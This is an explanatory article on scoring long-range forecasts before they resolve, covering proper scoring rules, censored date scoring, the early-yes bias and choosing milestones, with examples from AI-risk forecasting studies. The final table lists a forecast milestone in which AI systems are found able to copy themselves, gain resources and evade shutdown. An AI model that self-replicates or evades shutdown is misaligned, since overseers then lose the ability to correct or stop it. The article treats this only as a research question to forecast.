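# Scoring long-range technology forecasters before their main predictions resolve

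## Why score a forecast before its answer is known, and with what tools?

Forecast scoring means comparing a prediction with what happened and expressing the result as a number. Meteorologists developed much of the method, and they can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather the next day. A long-range forecast is one whose main question is answered ten or more years after the forecast is made. Nobody can check a 2026 forecast about 2050 until 2050. The *resolution* of a question is both the moment when somebody declares it answered and the rule they use to decide. An *interim score* is any score a forecaster receives before the main question resolves.

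People who rely on long-range forecasts usually have to act long before those forecasts resolve. A government decides this decade whether to build power plants for the electricity demand of 2045, and a foundation decides this year which line of medical research to back. The wait for an answer can outlast a career. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives the example of the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who published the first estimate of global warming from human carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus formed. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve soon are easy to score but may have little to do with the decision, while the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve.

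Forecasts about AI make the problem worse. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Waiting doesn't help with a claim like Irving's, because if everyone dies, nobody will be left to score it.

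In 2024 the newsletter AI Snake Oil argued that probabilities of AI-caused extinction were too unreliable to inform policy. Cotra, who disagrees with the newsletter about the danger itself, was more sympathetic to this argument than most people with similar worries. Cotra argues that science is deliberately slow so that people who start from different assumptions can come to agree on the evidence. But a funder who ignores every long-range probability still acts on some view of 2045, and that view is harder to check if it is unstated. Interim scores are worth having if they provide some of that shared evidence sooner.

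### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a resolution rule before anyone can score it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a website that collects and scores public forecasts, uses the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" The event is a landing by somebody who has not been there before, and the date is the end of 2029. A forecaster supplies the probability, say 35%. The resolution rule has to name who decides and on what evidence, and it has to cover awkward cases, such as whether a crash counts as a landing. "People will be back on the Moon fairly soon" can't be scored because it has no specific date, probability or resolution rule.

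Many long-range forecasts concern when something will happen, so the forecaster gives a date distribution, which spreads probability over the possible dates. It amounts to a long list of yes-or-no forecasts, such as a 35% chance that it happens by 2030, 60% by 2035 and 80% by 2040.

### Proper scoring rules

The obvious scoring rule, which gives forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, someone who said 80% gets 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it does not. Metaculus illustrates the problem with the question of whether a fair die will roll a six, which has a probability of one in six, or about 17%. A forecaster who reports a probability *p* expects a score of (1/6) × *p* + (5/6) × (1 − *p*), which is 0.72 for the honest report and 0.80 for a report of 5%. A report of zero has an even higher expected score. In general, forecasters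 do best under this rule by reporting 0% for any event they think less likely than not and 100% for any event they think more likely than not.

| Reported chance of a six | "Probability given to the truth" (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.833 | 0.167 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.800 | 0.153 | 0.542 |
| 16.7% (honest) | 0.722 | 0.139 | 0.451 |
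| 30% | 0.633 | 0.157 | 0.498 |

The figures are the average scores that a forecaster who knows the die is fair should expect. The honest report scores best in the last two columns, as a *proper scoring rule* requires. Under such a rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) states the condition formally. Let S(P, Q) be the average penalty that a person who believes Q expects after reporting P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. Some authors treat scores as rewards, but all three standard scores here are penalties, so lower is better.

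The **Brier score** is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who said 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting their real belief. If that belief is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *p* = *q*. The second term reflects uncertainty about the event, which the forecaster cannot change by reporting a different probability.

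The **log score** is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. For a date distribution, the score uses the forecaster's probability density at the actual date instead.

The Brier score and the log score diverge near 0% and 100%. Suppose two forecasters gave an event 1% and 0.1%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer the log score for rare catastrophes, where the whole disagreement may be over whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%. But under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Metaculus avoids this by not accepting probabilities below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

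Karger and colleagues also reject a harder objection, that scoring should penalize underestimating a catastrophe more than overestimating it because underestimating is a much worse mistake. They argue that policymakers can weigh the stakes after they receive an unbiased forecast, whereas an asymmetric rule would mix advocacy into the forecast itself. That seems right for interim scoring too, where the reader has no outcome to check the forecast against.

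The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) suits forecasts of a quantity, such as a date. Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the event has happened by time s, and let t be the time at which it happens. The CRPS adds up, over all times s, the squared gap between F(s) and the truth, which is 0 before t and 1 from t on: ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds. If a forecaster puts half the probability on 2030 and half on 2040, and the event comes in 2040, the forecast is off by 0.5 throughout the ten years between, so the score is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 years. A forecaster who put all the probability on 2030 would score 10 years, the number of years by which the forecast was wrong.

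The CRPS adds up the Brier score for "has it happened by year s?" over every year, so it penalizes a forecast that was nearly right less than one that was decades out. The log score ignores this distance. However, the CRPS needs an end date fixed beforehand. If a forecaster gives 10% to "never" and the event happens, their probability that it has happened stays at least 0.1 below the truth in every later year, and the sum grows without limit.

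A score that is not proper can rank a mistaken forecaster above a correct one. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulated 10,000 products that fail after three random stages, which together last six months on average. Two simulated forecasters knew how long the first two stages had taken. One gave the correct distribution for the last stage, and the other wrongly believed that it ran twice as fast. The linear score, which is the "probability given to the truth" rule applied to dates, favored the mistaken forecaster, with 0.670 against 0.502 for the correct one. The CRPS and the log score, for which lower is better, both favored the correct forecaster, with 0.495 against 0.576 on the CRPS and 0.992 against 1.290 on the log score. More cases would not have fixed the linear score's ranking, because the error comes from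 its formula.

In the same simulation, however, the ranking of two imperfect forecasters depended on the scoring rule. One knew only the first stage but used that knowledge correctly, while the other knew two stages but thought the last would take three times as long as it does. The first scored better on the CRPS, and the second scored better on the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Real forecasters are all imperfect, so evaluators should choose the rule before anyone sees the results.

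### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines calibration as statistical agreement between forecasts and observations, and *sharpness* as how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. It recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

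Two forecasters answer 100 questions, half of which turn out "yes". The first says 50% every time. The second says 80% on fifty of them, of which forty come true, and 20% on the other fifty, of which ten come true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.16 against 0.25) because that forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A proper score reflects both calibration and that ability.

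Calibration alone is easier to achieve than it looks. Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters over 10,000 rounds. One knew the true distribution each time, one always gave the long-run average distribution, and the other two made systematic errors. A standard calibration check, based on where each outcome fell within the forecast distribution, gave almost identical results for all four. Any such check also requires many resolved forecasts, so a person who has made one forecast about 2050 has no calibration, good or bad, on questions of that kind.

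### Measuring against a baseline

A Brier score of 0.16 means little by itself, because some questions are easy. Nobody landed on the Moon between 1973 and 2025, so a person who predicted "no landing" each year would have been right 53 times in a row without any insight into space programmes. Forecast evaluators therefore compare a forecaster with a *baseline*, a simple forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, advise using several baselines, including naive ones, because the person proposing a new method may otherwise choose baselines that make it look good. The forecaster and the baselines must also be scored on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores on different sets of questions reflect the difficulty of the questions as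 well as the forecaster's ability.

The comparison is usually expressed as a *skill score*, the percentage improvement over the baseline's score. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. The distortion can be large when there are few questions. Suppose the baseline gives an event 10% and a forecaster believes 20%. With a single question and the Brier score, the forecaster's best report is about 0.3%, because the baseline's penalty is so small when the event doesn't happen that a slight improvement on it is a large percentage. The distortion shrinks as the number of independent questions grows, but a long-range forecaster may have only a handful. Subtracting the baseline's penalty avoids the problem, since the forecaster's report doesn't affect the number subtracted.

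Metaculus builds its Baseline score from the log score in this additive way. On a yes-or-no question, a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores +100. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80% scores +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 28. Reporting 90% instead would lower the expected score to about 21. The site's Peer score compares the forecaster with the other people who answered the question, rather than with a fixed 50% forecast, by averaging the differences between the forecaster's log score and each of theirs.

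Averaging over time can also make a proper score improper. The Moon question can resolve "yes" on any day, but "no" only at the end. If a site averaged scores only over the days the question stayed open, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the days after an early "yes" as zero, so each day's weight is fixed in advance.

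### Ana and Ben

As a running example, suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, are predicting when a new kind of device will go on sale, as determined by a named public register. Both think the event is equally likely to happen at any time if it hasn't happened already, but Ana puts the rate at 10% a year and Ben at 2%. Ana's probability that the event happens within *t* years is therefore 1 − e^(−0.10*t*), and Ben's is 1 − e^(−0.02*t*). Ana's median, the point by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is about 7 years away, and Ben's is about 35.

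| Probability that the event has happened within | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 2% |
| 5 years | 39% | 10% |
| 10 years | 63% | 18% |
| 20 years | 86% | 33% |
| 35 years | 97% | 50% |

If the device is still not on sale five years from now, someone who must choose between Ana and Ben can compare them in four ways without waiting longer. Censored scoring scores only the part of each date distribution that the years already past have tested. Ana and Ben may also disagree about milestones, which are earlier, checkable events that bear on the main one, such as a working prototype. They can give conditional forecasts, the probability of the device given that some other event happens, which can be scored if that event happens. Finally, a scorer can compare their forecasts with those of other forecasters without using any outcome, as in reciprocal scoring, where teams predict each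 other's answers and can learn how well they did within days.

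## What can be scored in a date forecast while the event has not happened?

A date forecast gives probabilities for many years, so part of it can be scored as each year passes. Ana gave the new device a 45% chance of going on sale within six years, and Ben gave it 11%. If the register still lists no such device after six years, Ana will have given 55% to what happened and Ben 89%. Statisticians call a date *censored* when they know only that it is later than today. They have long dealt with this problem in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Censored scoring marks forecasters only on the years that have passed.

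### How censored scoring works

Taggart and colleagues treat the case where the scorer picks a check date, τ, beforehand and applies it to everybody. Let F(τ) be the probability a forecaster gave to the event happening by τ, and f(t) the probability density they gave to the date t. The *threshold-weighted log score* charges

- −ln f(t) if the event came at time t, before the check date;
- −ln(1 − F(τ)) if the event has not come by the check date.

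A date forecast can be scored at a time τ before the event has happened, using the right-censored log score. If the event has not happened by τ, the score is the log of the probability that the forecast gave to it happening after τ. If it has happened, the score is the usual log score for a date, which is the log of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual date.

Under this rule, forecasters cannot expect to improve their scores by misreporting their beliefs. The rule is equivalent to moving all the probability a forecaster placed after τ onto τ itself, treating any event that has not yet happened as if it happened at τ, and then applying a proper score. A forecaster who believes the original distribution must also believe the modified one, so the score stays proper. Two forecasters who agree up to τ get the same score, however much they disagree about later years. Forecasters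 can also give some probability to "never", which the rule treats like any date after τ.

Ana gave six quiet years a probability of e^(−0.6), for a log penalty of 0.60. Ben gave them e^(−0.12), for a penalty of 0.12. The difference of 0.48 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^0.48, or about 1.6 to 1 in Ben's favor. This is a small lead, the same as Ben would gain if a single event happened that Ben had given 80% and Ana 50%. A reader who trusted them equally at the start should now favor Ben by about 62 to 38.

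Suppose the device then goes on sale at the seven-year mark. Ana's density at seven years is 0.10 × e^(−0.7), about 0.050 per year, and Ben's is 0.02 × e^(−0.14), about 0.017, so the full record now favors Ana by about 2.9 to 1. The seven years without the device had favored Ben by 1.75 to 1, but Ana's yearly rate was five times Ben's, so the device's arrival shifted the ratio toward her by a factor of five.

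| Time since the forecast | If nothing has happened by then | If the event happens at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Ben, 1.1 to 1 | Ana, 4.6 to 1 |
| 6 years | Ben, 1.6 to 1 | Ana, 3.1 to 1 |
| 7 years | Ben, 1.8 to 1 | Ana, 2.9 to 1 |
| 10 years | Ben, 2.2 to 1 | Ana, 2.2 to 1 |
| 20 years | Ben, 5.0 to 1 | about even |
| 30 years | Ben, 11 to 1 | Ben, 2.2 to 1 |

If the event keeps not happening, it would take about 29 years for that alone to put Ben ten to one ahead. After the same six years, a third forecaster with a rate of 50% a year would trail Ben by about 18 to 1, while someone with a rate of 1% a year would lead him by only 1.06 to 1. So a censored score can discredit a reckless short forecast within a few years, but it gives little evidence about whether 2060 was a better guess than 2090.

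The CRPS also has a censored version, which adds up the squared gap between forecast and truth only up to the check date τ: ∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds. After six years without the event, Ana's penalty is 0.47 years and Ben's is 0.03 years.

With the CRPS, the scorer has to fix the check date in advance. If the scorer stopped the clock on the day the device went on sale, at year seven, the CRPS would be 0.70 for Ana and 0.04 for Ben, even though Ben had thought the event much less likely. Stopping the clock at the event always makes "never" the best forecast. With a check fixed in advance at year ten, Ana scores 1.26 and Ben 2.18, which is the sensible order. The log score is less sensitive to the check date, because it is −ln f(7) whether the check comes the next day or three years later.

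Censored cases can still separate forecasters when there are enough of them. Taggart and colleagues compared two flood forecasting systems on an Australian river catchment, using 665 issue times and a seven-day horizon. In more than 81% of those cases, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the week. One system still had a better censored CRPS, 3.29 hours against 3.74, and a gap that large would be unusual if the two were equally good (p = 0.03). A long-range forecaster has far fewer than 665 cases, and this limits the method more than its formulas do.

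### Scoring a median, a quantile or a mean

Many forecasters publish one date rather than a whole distribution. Whether anyone can score it early depends on what kind of date it is.

A forecaster's median date can be scored before the event happens. The scorer moves any date later than the check date, forecast or actual, back to the check date, and the penalty is half the remaining gap. Ana's median is 6.9 years and Ben's is 34.7. After six years without the event, both medians are later than the check date, so both penalties are zero and the forecasters tie. After ten years without the event, Ana's median is 3.1 years too early, so her penalty is 1.5, and Ben's is still zero.

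Other quantiles are scored in the same way, but with unequal penalties for dates that prove too early and too late. For the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 10% chance, the penalty is a tenth of the gap if the date proves too early and nine tenths if it proves too late. That date is 1.1 years for Ana and 5.3 for Ben, so after six years without the event, Ana's penalty is 0.49 and Ben's is 0.07. Anyone who plans to compare forecasters soon should therefore ask for early quantiles as well as medians. Late quantiles take much longer to become informative. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation of products that fail after three random stages, two forecasters gave dates for the 90% point, and at a six-month check both dates were still in the future in about 97% of cases. Ten thousand products were too few to separate the forecasters, but half a million were enough.

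A mean, or "expected date", cannot be scored fairly before the event happens. For example, one forecaster might put 90% on 2030 and 10% on 2040, while another puts 90% on 2030 and 10% on 2060. Their means are 2031 and 2033. If the check date is 2035, both forecasters expect exactly the same observations by then. A score that depends only on those observations cannot make 2031 the best answer for one and 2033 the best answer for the other. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring formula avoids this problem. Expected dates collected for 2050 questions therefore cannot be scored fairly until the last event has happened.

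### Why marking only the resolved cases goes wrong

One shortcut is to wait for some forecasts to resolve and score only those with an ordinary proper rule. Taggart and colleagues tried this on their 10,000 simulated products after four months, when about 21% had failed. All the forecasters below except the "one-stage" forecaster knew how long the first two stages had taken, but they differed in what they believed about the last stage.

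| Mean penalty (lower is better) | Correct | Too early (last stage twice as fast) | Too late (last stage three times as long) | One-stage (correct, but knows less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, only products that failed by month 4 | 0.315 | **0.237** | 1.127 | 0.841 |
| Censored CRPS, check at month 6 | **0.232** | 0.275 | 0.380 | 0.440 |
| Censored CRPS, check at month 12 | **0.479** | 0.558 | 0.943 | 0.920 |
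| Censored log score, check at month 6 | **0.546** | 0.711 | 0.786 | 1.140 |
| Censored log score, check at month 12 | **0.969** | 1.260 | 1.397 | 1.827 |

Among resolved cases alone, the forecaster who predicts too early gets the best score. The products that fail by month four tend to be those whose last stage was short by chance, so the sample resembles what this forecaster wrongly expects. The CRPS is proper, but the scorer has applied it to a sample selected by the outcomes. If only resolved cases are scored, forecasters do best by forecasting as if the event were certain to happen before the check date.

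The survival-CRPS, a published scoring rule, can also favor a wrong forecast. It applies the full continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to events that have happened by the check date, and only the part of the score before that date to events that have not. Forecasters can therefore move all their later probability to just after the check date, which lowers their penalty if the event has happened and doesn't raise it if the event has not. With a check at two months, the forecaster whose dates were too early again beat the correct one, scoring 0.005 against 0.007 (lower is better).

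The censored scores rank the correct forecaster first at both dates, but the order of the others can change. On the censored CRPS, the too-late forecaster beats the one-stage forecaster at month six and loses to it at month twelve. The interim leader may be ahead only because the score does not yet heavily penalize its kind of error.

### The early-yes bias of "by 2050" questions

The same selection is a bigger problem for yes-or-no questions. Like the Moon question, "will X happen by 2050?" can resolve "no" only at the deadline, so any such question that resolves earlier resolves "yes".

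Suppose somebody writes 100 such questions in 2025, of which 15 will resolve yes by 2035 and 40 by 2050. One forecaster says 90% to everything, and another says 40%. On the 15 questions resolved by 2035, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.01 and the second's is 0.36. On all 100, in 2050, the scores are 0.49 and 0.24. For fifteen years or more, the worse forecaster would rank far ahead on the public record. Adding questions would not help, since the bias comes from which questions resolve early. Predictions that something will *not* happen before some date have the opposite problem, since they can only resolve early as false.

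The solution is to ask for a probability at the check date too. If the honest forecaster had also said 18% by 2035 and the other 60% by 2035 (roughly what steady yearly rates would imply), all 100 questions could be scored in 2035, including the 85 where the event had not happened. The Brier scores would then be 0.13 for the honest forecaster and 0.33 for the other, and lower is better. If nobody asked in 2025, a scorer could still estimate the 2035 probabilities by assuming a steady rate, but the score would then partly depend on that assumption. This would be unfair to a forecaster who expected a breakthrough in the 2040s, because a steady rate would overstate their probability for 2035.

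### Questions that close early

The Moon question also showed that forecasters can gain by exaggerating early on if a site averages scores only over the days a question stayed open. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and on other sites built by Cultivate Labs. The rule averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the average by the share of the question's life for which they had a forecast standing. If a 100-day question resolved on day 10, the site took its life to be 10 days. Someone who had a forecast standing on all ten days got full credit for them, instead of the tenth they would have received if the question had run to its end.

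Their proof uses one example. A question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks. Otherwise nothing happens and it resolves "no" after 52 weeks. The forecaster reports *p* for the first two weeks and 0% after that, when the answer is obvious. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life, and the penalty is (1 − *p*)². If it doesn't, they are 2 weeks out of 52, and the penalty is (2/52) × *p*². The expected penalty is

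0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²,

which is lowest at *p* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. So a forecaster who believes 10% should report 74%, and the honest report costs more than three times as much on average. The usual defense of comparing each forecaster with the crowd makes no difference, since nobody's own report changes the crowd's penalty.

The distortion grows as the window for an early "yes" shrinks. If a two-year question has a 1% chance of resolving "yes" on its first day, the forecast with the best expected score for that day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they seem to have entered the 1% as 1 in their formula.) Long-range questions about sudden events, such as wars, have this form.

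The proposed fix is to divide by the question's scheduled length, which neither the forecast nor the event can change. In the example, the two weeks then count as 2/52 whether or not the event happens, so the factor cancels and the best report is again 10%. A check date set in advance works on the same principle. The drawback is that a forecaster who correctly predicted an early event gets a small score, which users find baffling.

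Sempere and Lawsen show one question, on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister by April 2021, where the crowd's forecast started too high and fell later, roughly as the flawed rule would encourage. One question can't show how much harm the rule did in practice, because the crowd may have honestly overrated the chance, and Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone gamed it on purpose. Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told them that it already knew of the flaw. It had raised the matter during the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament of the early 2010s, but the other participants voted against changing the rule. The flaw matters for the reputation of superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing research teams, first identified during that tournament. Sempere and Lawsen guess that exploiting the rule might have been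 worth 10% to 20%, while the superforecasters' reported margin over the other research teams was 35% to 72%. If those figures are right, the superforecasters still did better than the other teams, but by a smaller margin.

No scoring formula fixes the problem that forecasters may not expect to be around for the result, so even a proper scoring rule can fail. A forecaster in the top 1% on one site explained a high forecast on a question about antitrust lawsuits by saying that a "yes" would bring many points, while a "no" would come about five years later, when the forecaster would no longer care. This must be the normal case over 25 years, which is a good argument for paying forecasters at check dates along the way.

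### Should late forecasts count more than early ones?

Dividing by the scheduled length handles questions that close early, but not forecasters who start late. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that the usual tournament score averages only over the days when a person had a forecast standing. Since questions generally get easier as they near their end, people can improve their average by waiting. Some studies fill the missing days with the group's average score, but the group also improves over time, so waiting still helps a person's score.

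Their alternative, the *time-weighted Brier score*, treats each missing day as a 50–50 forecast and gives later days more weight. By default the weights rise linearly, so day 80 counts twice as much as day 40. They reason that late errors, made when evidence is plentiful, reveal poor judgment more clearly than early ones, and that someone who was right at the start and wrong at the end was probably lucky at the start. In their simulations, scores that accounted for timing tracked forecasters' true ability better than the plain average did. They also rescored a four-year geopolitical tournament with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. The new score changed the rankings, and the results suggested that training in probability and working in teams, which earlier research had credited with improving accuracy, may not improve foresight in this sense.

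The straight-line version is recommended partly because superforecasters score better under it than under the other rules. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers had picked the superforecasters for their Brier scores.

Penalizing missing days seems right for long questions too, but rising weights do not. On a 25-year question, weights that rise in a straight line give the first five years only 4% of the total and the second half 75%. But the people who build the power plants or fund the research act on what forecasters say in the first few years. Schuler and colleagues answer that early accuracy will help decision-makers consistently only if it is based on real skill. That is true, but a score that nearly ignores the early years is a poor way to find that skill. Equal weights, set at the start, look like the better default.

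The rising weights also make the early-closing problem worse if the scorer divides by the number of days the question actually stayed open, as the published formula does when taken literally. In the 10% example, the best report for the first two weeks would rise from 74% to about 99%. Dividing by the scheduled length fixes this too.

### What the platforms do now

Metaculus dealt with early closing before Sempere and Lawsen wrote. Its *New scoring system* (2016) announced a switch to time-averaged scores, meant to reward people for being right early and for a long time, and said the change also fixed a concern about early resolutions. Metaculus still scores the days after an early "yes" as zero. According to *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores*, it has also ranked long questions separately since a redesign in late 2023, for instance in a five-year group for questions that opened and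 closed between 2021 and 2025.

That solves the incentive problem for each question, but a record read halfway through still has the early-yes bias because the "no" answers are missing from it.

There is less evidence that the Cultivate Labs sites have corrected their scoring rules. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen in 2021 that the private platform for its professional superforecasters used a proper rule, but it is unclear whether its public site, Good Judgment Open, has changed its rule. CSET-Foretell, a Georgetown University site that used the flawed rule, became INFER at the University of Maryland and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in September 2024, still described plain and relative Brier scores and mentioned no correction for early closing.

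That program has since ended. Its archive, the RAND Forecasting Initiative website, keeps the forecasters' rankings by relative Brier score and lists 409 published questions, of which 298 received a score. Because the platform is closed, it will not score forecasts for 2050.

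## Which intermediate milestones tell rival forecasters apart, and how many are needed?

Six years without the new device favored Ben over Ana by only 1.6 to 1. Getting stronger evidence that early requires scoring their forecasts of other events, such as the completion of a working prototype. Such a milestone helps only if Ana and Ben gave it different probabilities.

### Likelihood ratios

Suppose Ana gives a 60% chance to a working prototype within three years, and Ben gives it 15%. The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave it. If the prototype arrives, the ratio is 60/15, or 4 to 1 in Ana's favor. If it doesn't, Ben gave that outcome 85% and Ana gave it 40%, so the ratio is about 2.1 to 1 in Ben's favor. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should favor Ana by 80 to 20 if the prototype arrives, or Ben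 by 68 to 32 if it doesn't.

If both had said 60%, the ratio would be 1 to 1 whatever happened. The prototype might still be important news about the device, but it would give no reason to trust one forecaster over the other.

As in censored scoring, the gap between the two log penalties is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so Ana gains 1.39 on Ben if the prototype arrives, and Ben gains 0.75 on Ana if it doesn't. These gaps add up over independent milestones. If Ana's probabilities are the true ones, she gains an average of 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 0.75, or about 0.53, from each milestone like the prototype. A lead of 10 to 1 is 2.30 on the same scale, so she needs roughly four or five such milestones to reach it.

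| Ana's and Ben's probabilities | If it happens | If it doesn't | Milestones for a 10 to 1 lead, if Ana is right | If Ben is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 15% | Ana, 4 to 1 | Ben, 2.1 to 1 | about 4 | about 5 |
| 90% and 50% | Ana, 1.8 to 1 | Ben, 5 to 1 | about 6 | about 5 |
| 5% and 1% | Ana, 5 to 1 | Ben, 1.04 to 1 | about 56 | about 93 |
| 40% and 30% | Ana, 1.3 to 1 | Ben, 1.2 to 1 | about 102 | about 107 |

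Rare events make poor milestones. If Ana gives an event a 5% chance and Ben gives it 1%, seeing it happen would strongly favor Ana, but it probably won't happen, and its absence would barely favor Ben. Milestones on which forecasters disagree only mildly are no better. Telling apart two forecasters who say 40% and 30% would take about a hundred independent milestones, far more than anybody is likely to write for one long-range question.

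### What a scored milestone leaves untested

A forecast of a long-range event L is connected to a milestone M by an identity, the bridge equation:

P(L) = P(L|M) × P(M) + P(L|not M) × P(not M)

Let L be the long-range event, the device going on sale within 16 years, and let M be the milestone, the prototype arriving within three years. Ben gives M a probability of 15%. Ben's probability for L is 70% if M happens, written P(L|M), and 20% if it doesn't. Ben's overall probability for L must then be 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.275. When the three years are up, Ben has to move that forecast to 70% or 20%, unless Ben has learned something else in the meantime.

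The equation also limits how likely a milestone can be if it would greatly raise the forecast, because P(L|M) × P(M) can't exceed P(L). For example, someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%.

Scoring the prototype tests Ben's 15% but not the 70% chance of the device if the prototype arrives. A third forecaster who also gave the prototype 15%, but gave the device only 30% if the prototype arrives, would tie with Ben on the milestone despite disagreeing sharply about what it means for the device. So a reader who picks Ana because she won on the prototype is assuming that people who predict prototypes well also predict what follows from them well. That may be true, but the milestone score is no evidence for it.

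### How to choose milestones

A good milestone needs a likelihood ratio far from 1 and a strong connection to L. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, measure the connection by *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about L from finding out whether M happened. Let D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which is the log-score gain from moving from probability b to probability a when a is correct. Then

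value of information = P(M) × D(P(L|M), P(L)) + P(not M) × D(P(L|not M), P(L))

The researchers divide this by the value of learning L itself to get the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the milestone should remove. For Ben and the prototype, the share is about 12%. The calculation uses only one person's probabilities, so the share can be high even for a milestone on which everybody agrees.

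McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this measure to look for milestones that bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for an event that was at least 10% likely and would raise their estimate of extinction risk a lot, then for later events on the same path. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of events with a probability of extinction attached to each branch. Staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with proper resolution rules.

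Eight superforecasters then gave one-minute forecasts on all 75 questions. After a first filter, they spent about 20 minutes on each surviving question, and most of the eight later rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold. Nine of the 13 new questions that reached this stage scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). A question about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections or housing reduced a superforecaster's uncertainty by 3.55% on average. The reduction was 0.27% for a well-known bet about whether a machine will pass the Turing test and almost zero for a question about language models playing chess.

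The 3.55% depended mostly on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For every question, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. Two of seven superforecasters also roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction between the main survey and a follow-up seven to ten months later, and McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether events or the exercise itself had caused the change. The numbers are people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and the researchers suggest checking from 2030 whether they do.

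The more informative milestones resolve too late to help anyone choose a forecaster this decade. In a separate survey of experts who were worried about AI, questions resolving by 2030 removed 0.63% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070.

Value of information is measured for one forecaster at a time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited two opposing camps, so their results can also show which milestones would tell the camps apart. Eleven "concerned" participants initially gave a median 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, gave 0.1%. After the two sides spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, arguing on video calls and proposing milestones that might settle the disagreement, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

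Participants gave probabilities for more than thirty milestones, nearly all resolving by 2030. The ratios below are calculated from the two camps' median probabilities, so they describe the groups rather than any particular pair of people.

| Milestone by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | If it happens | If it doesn't | Catastrophe if it happens (concerned, skeptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | Concerned, 8 to 1 | Skeptics, 4.5 to 1 | 21%, 0.1% |
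| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Concerned, 25 to 1 | Skeptics, 1.3 to 1 | 25%, 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | Concerned, 5.8 to 1 | Skeptics, 1.1 to 1 | 40%, 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human aims | 5% | 5% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 2%, 0.1% |

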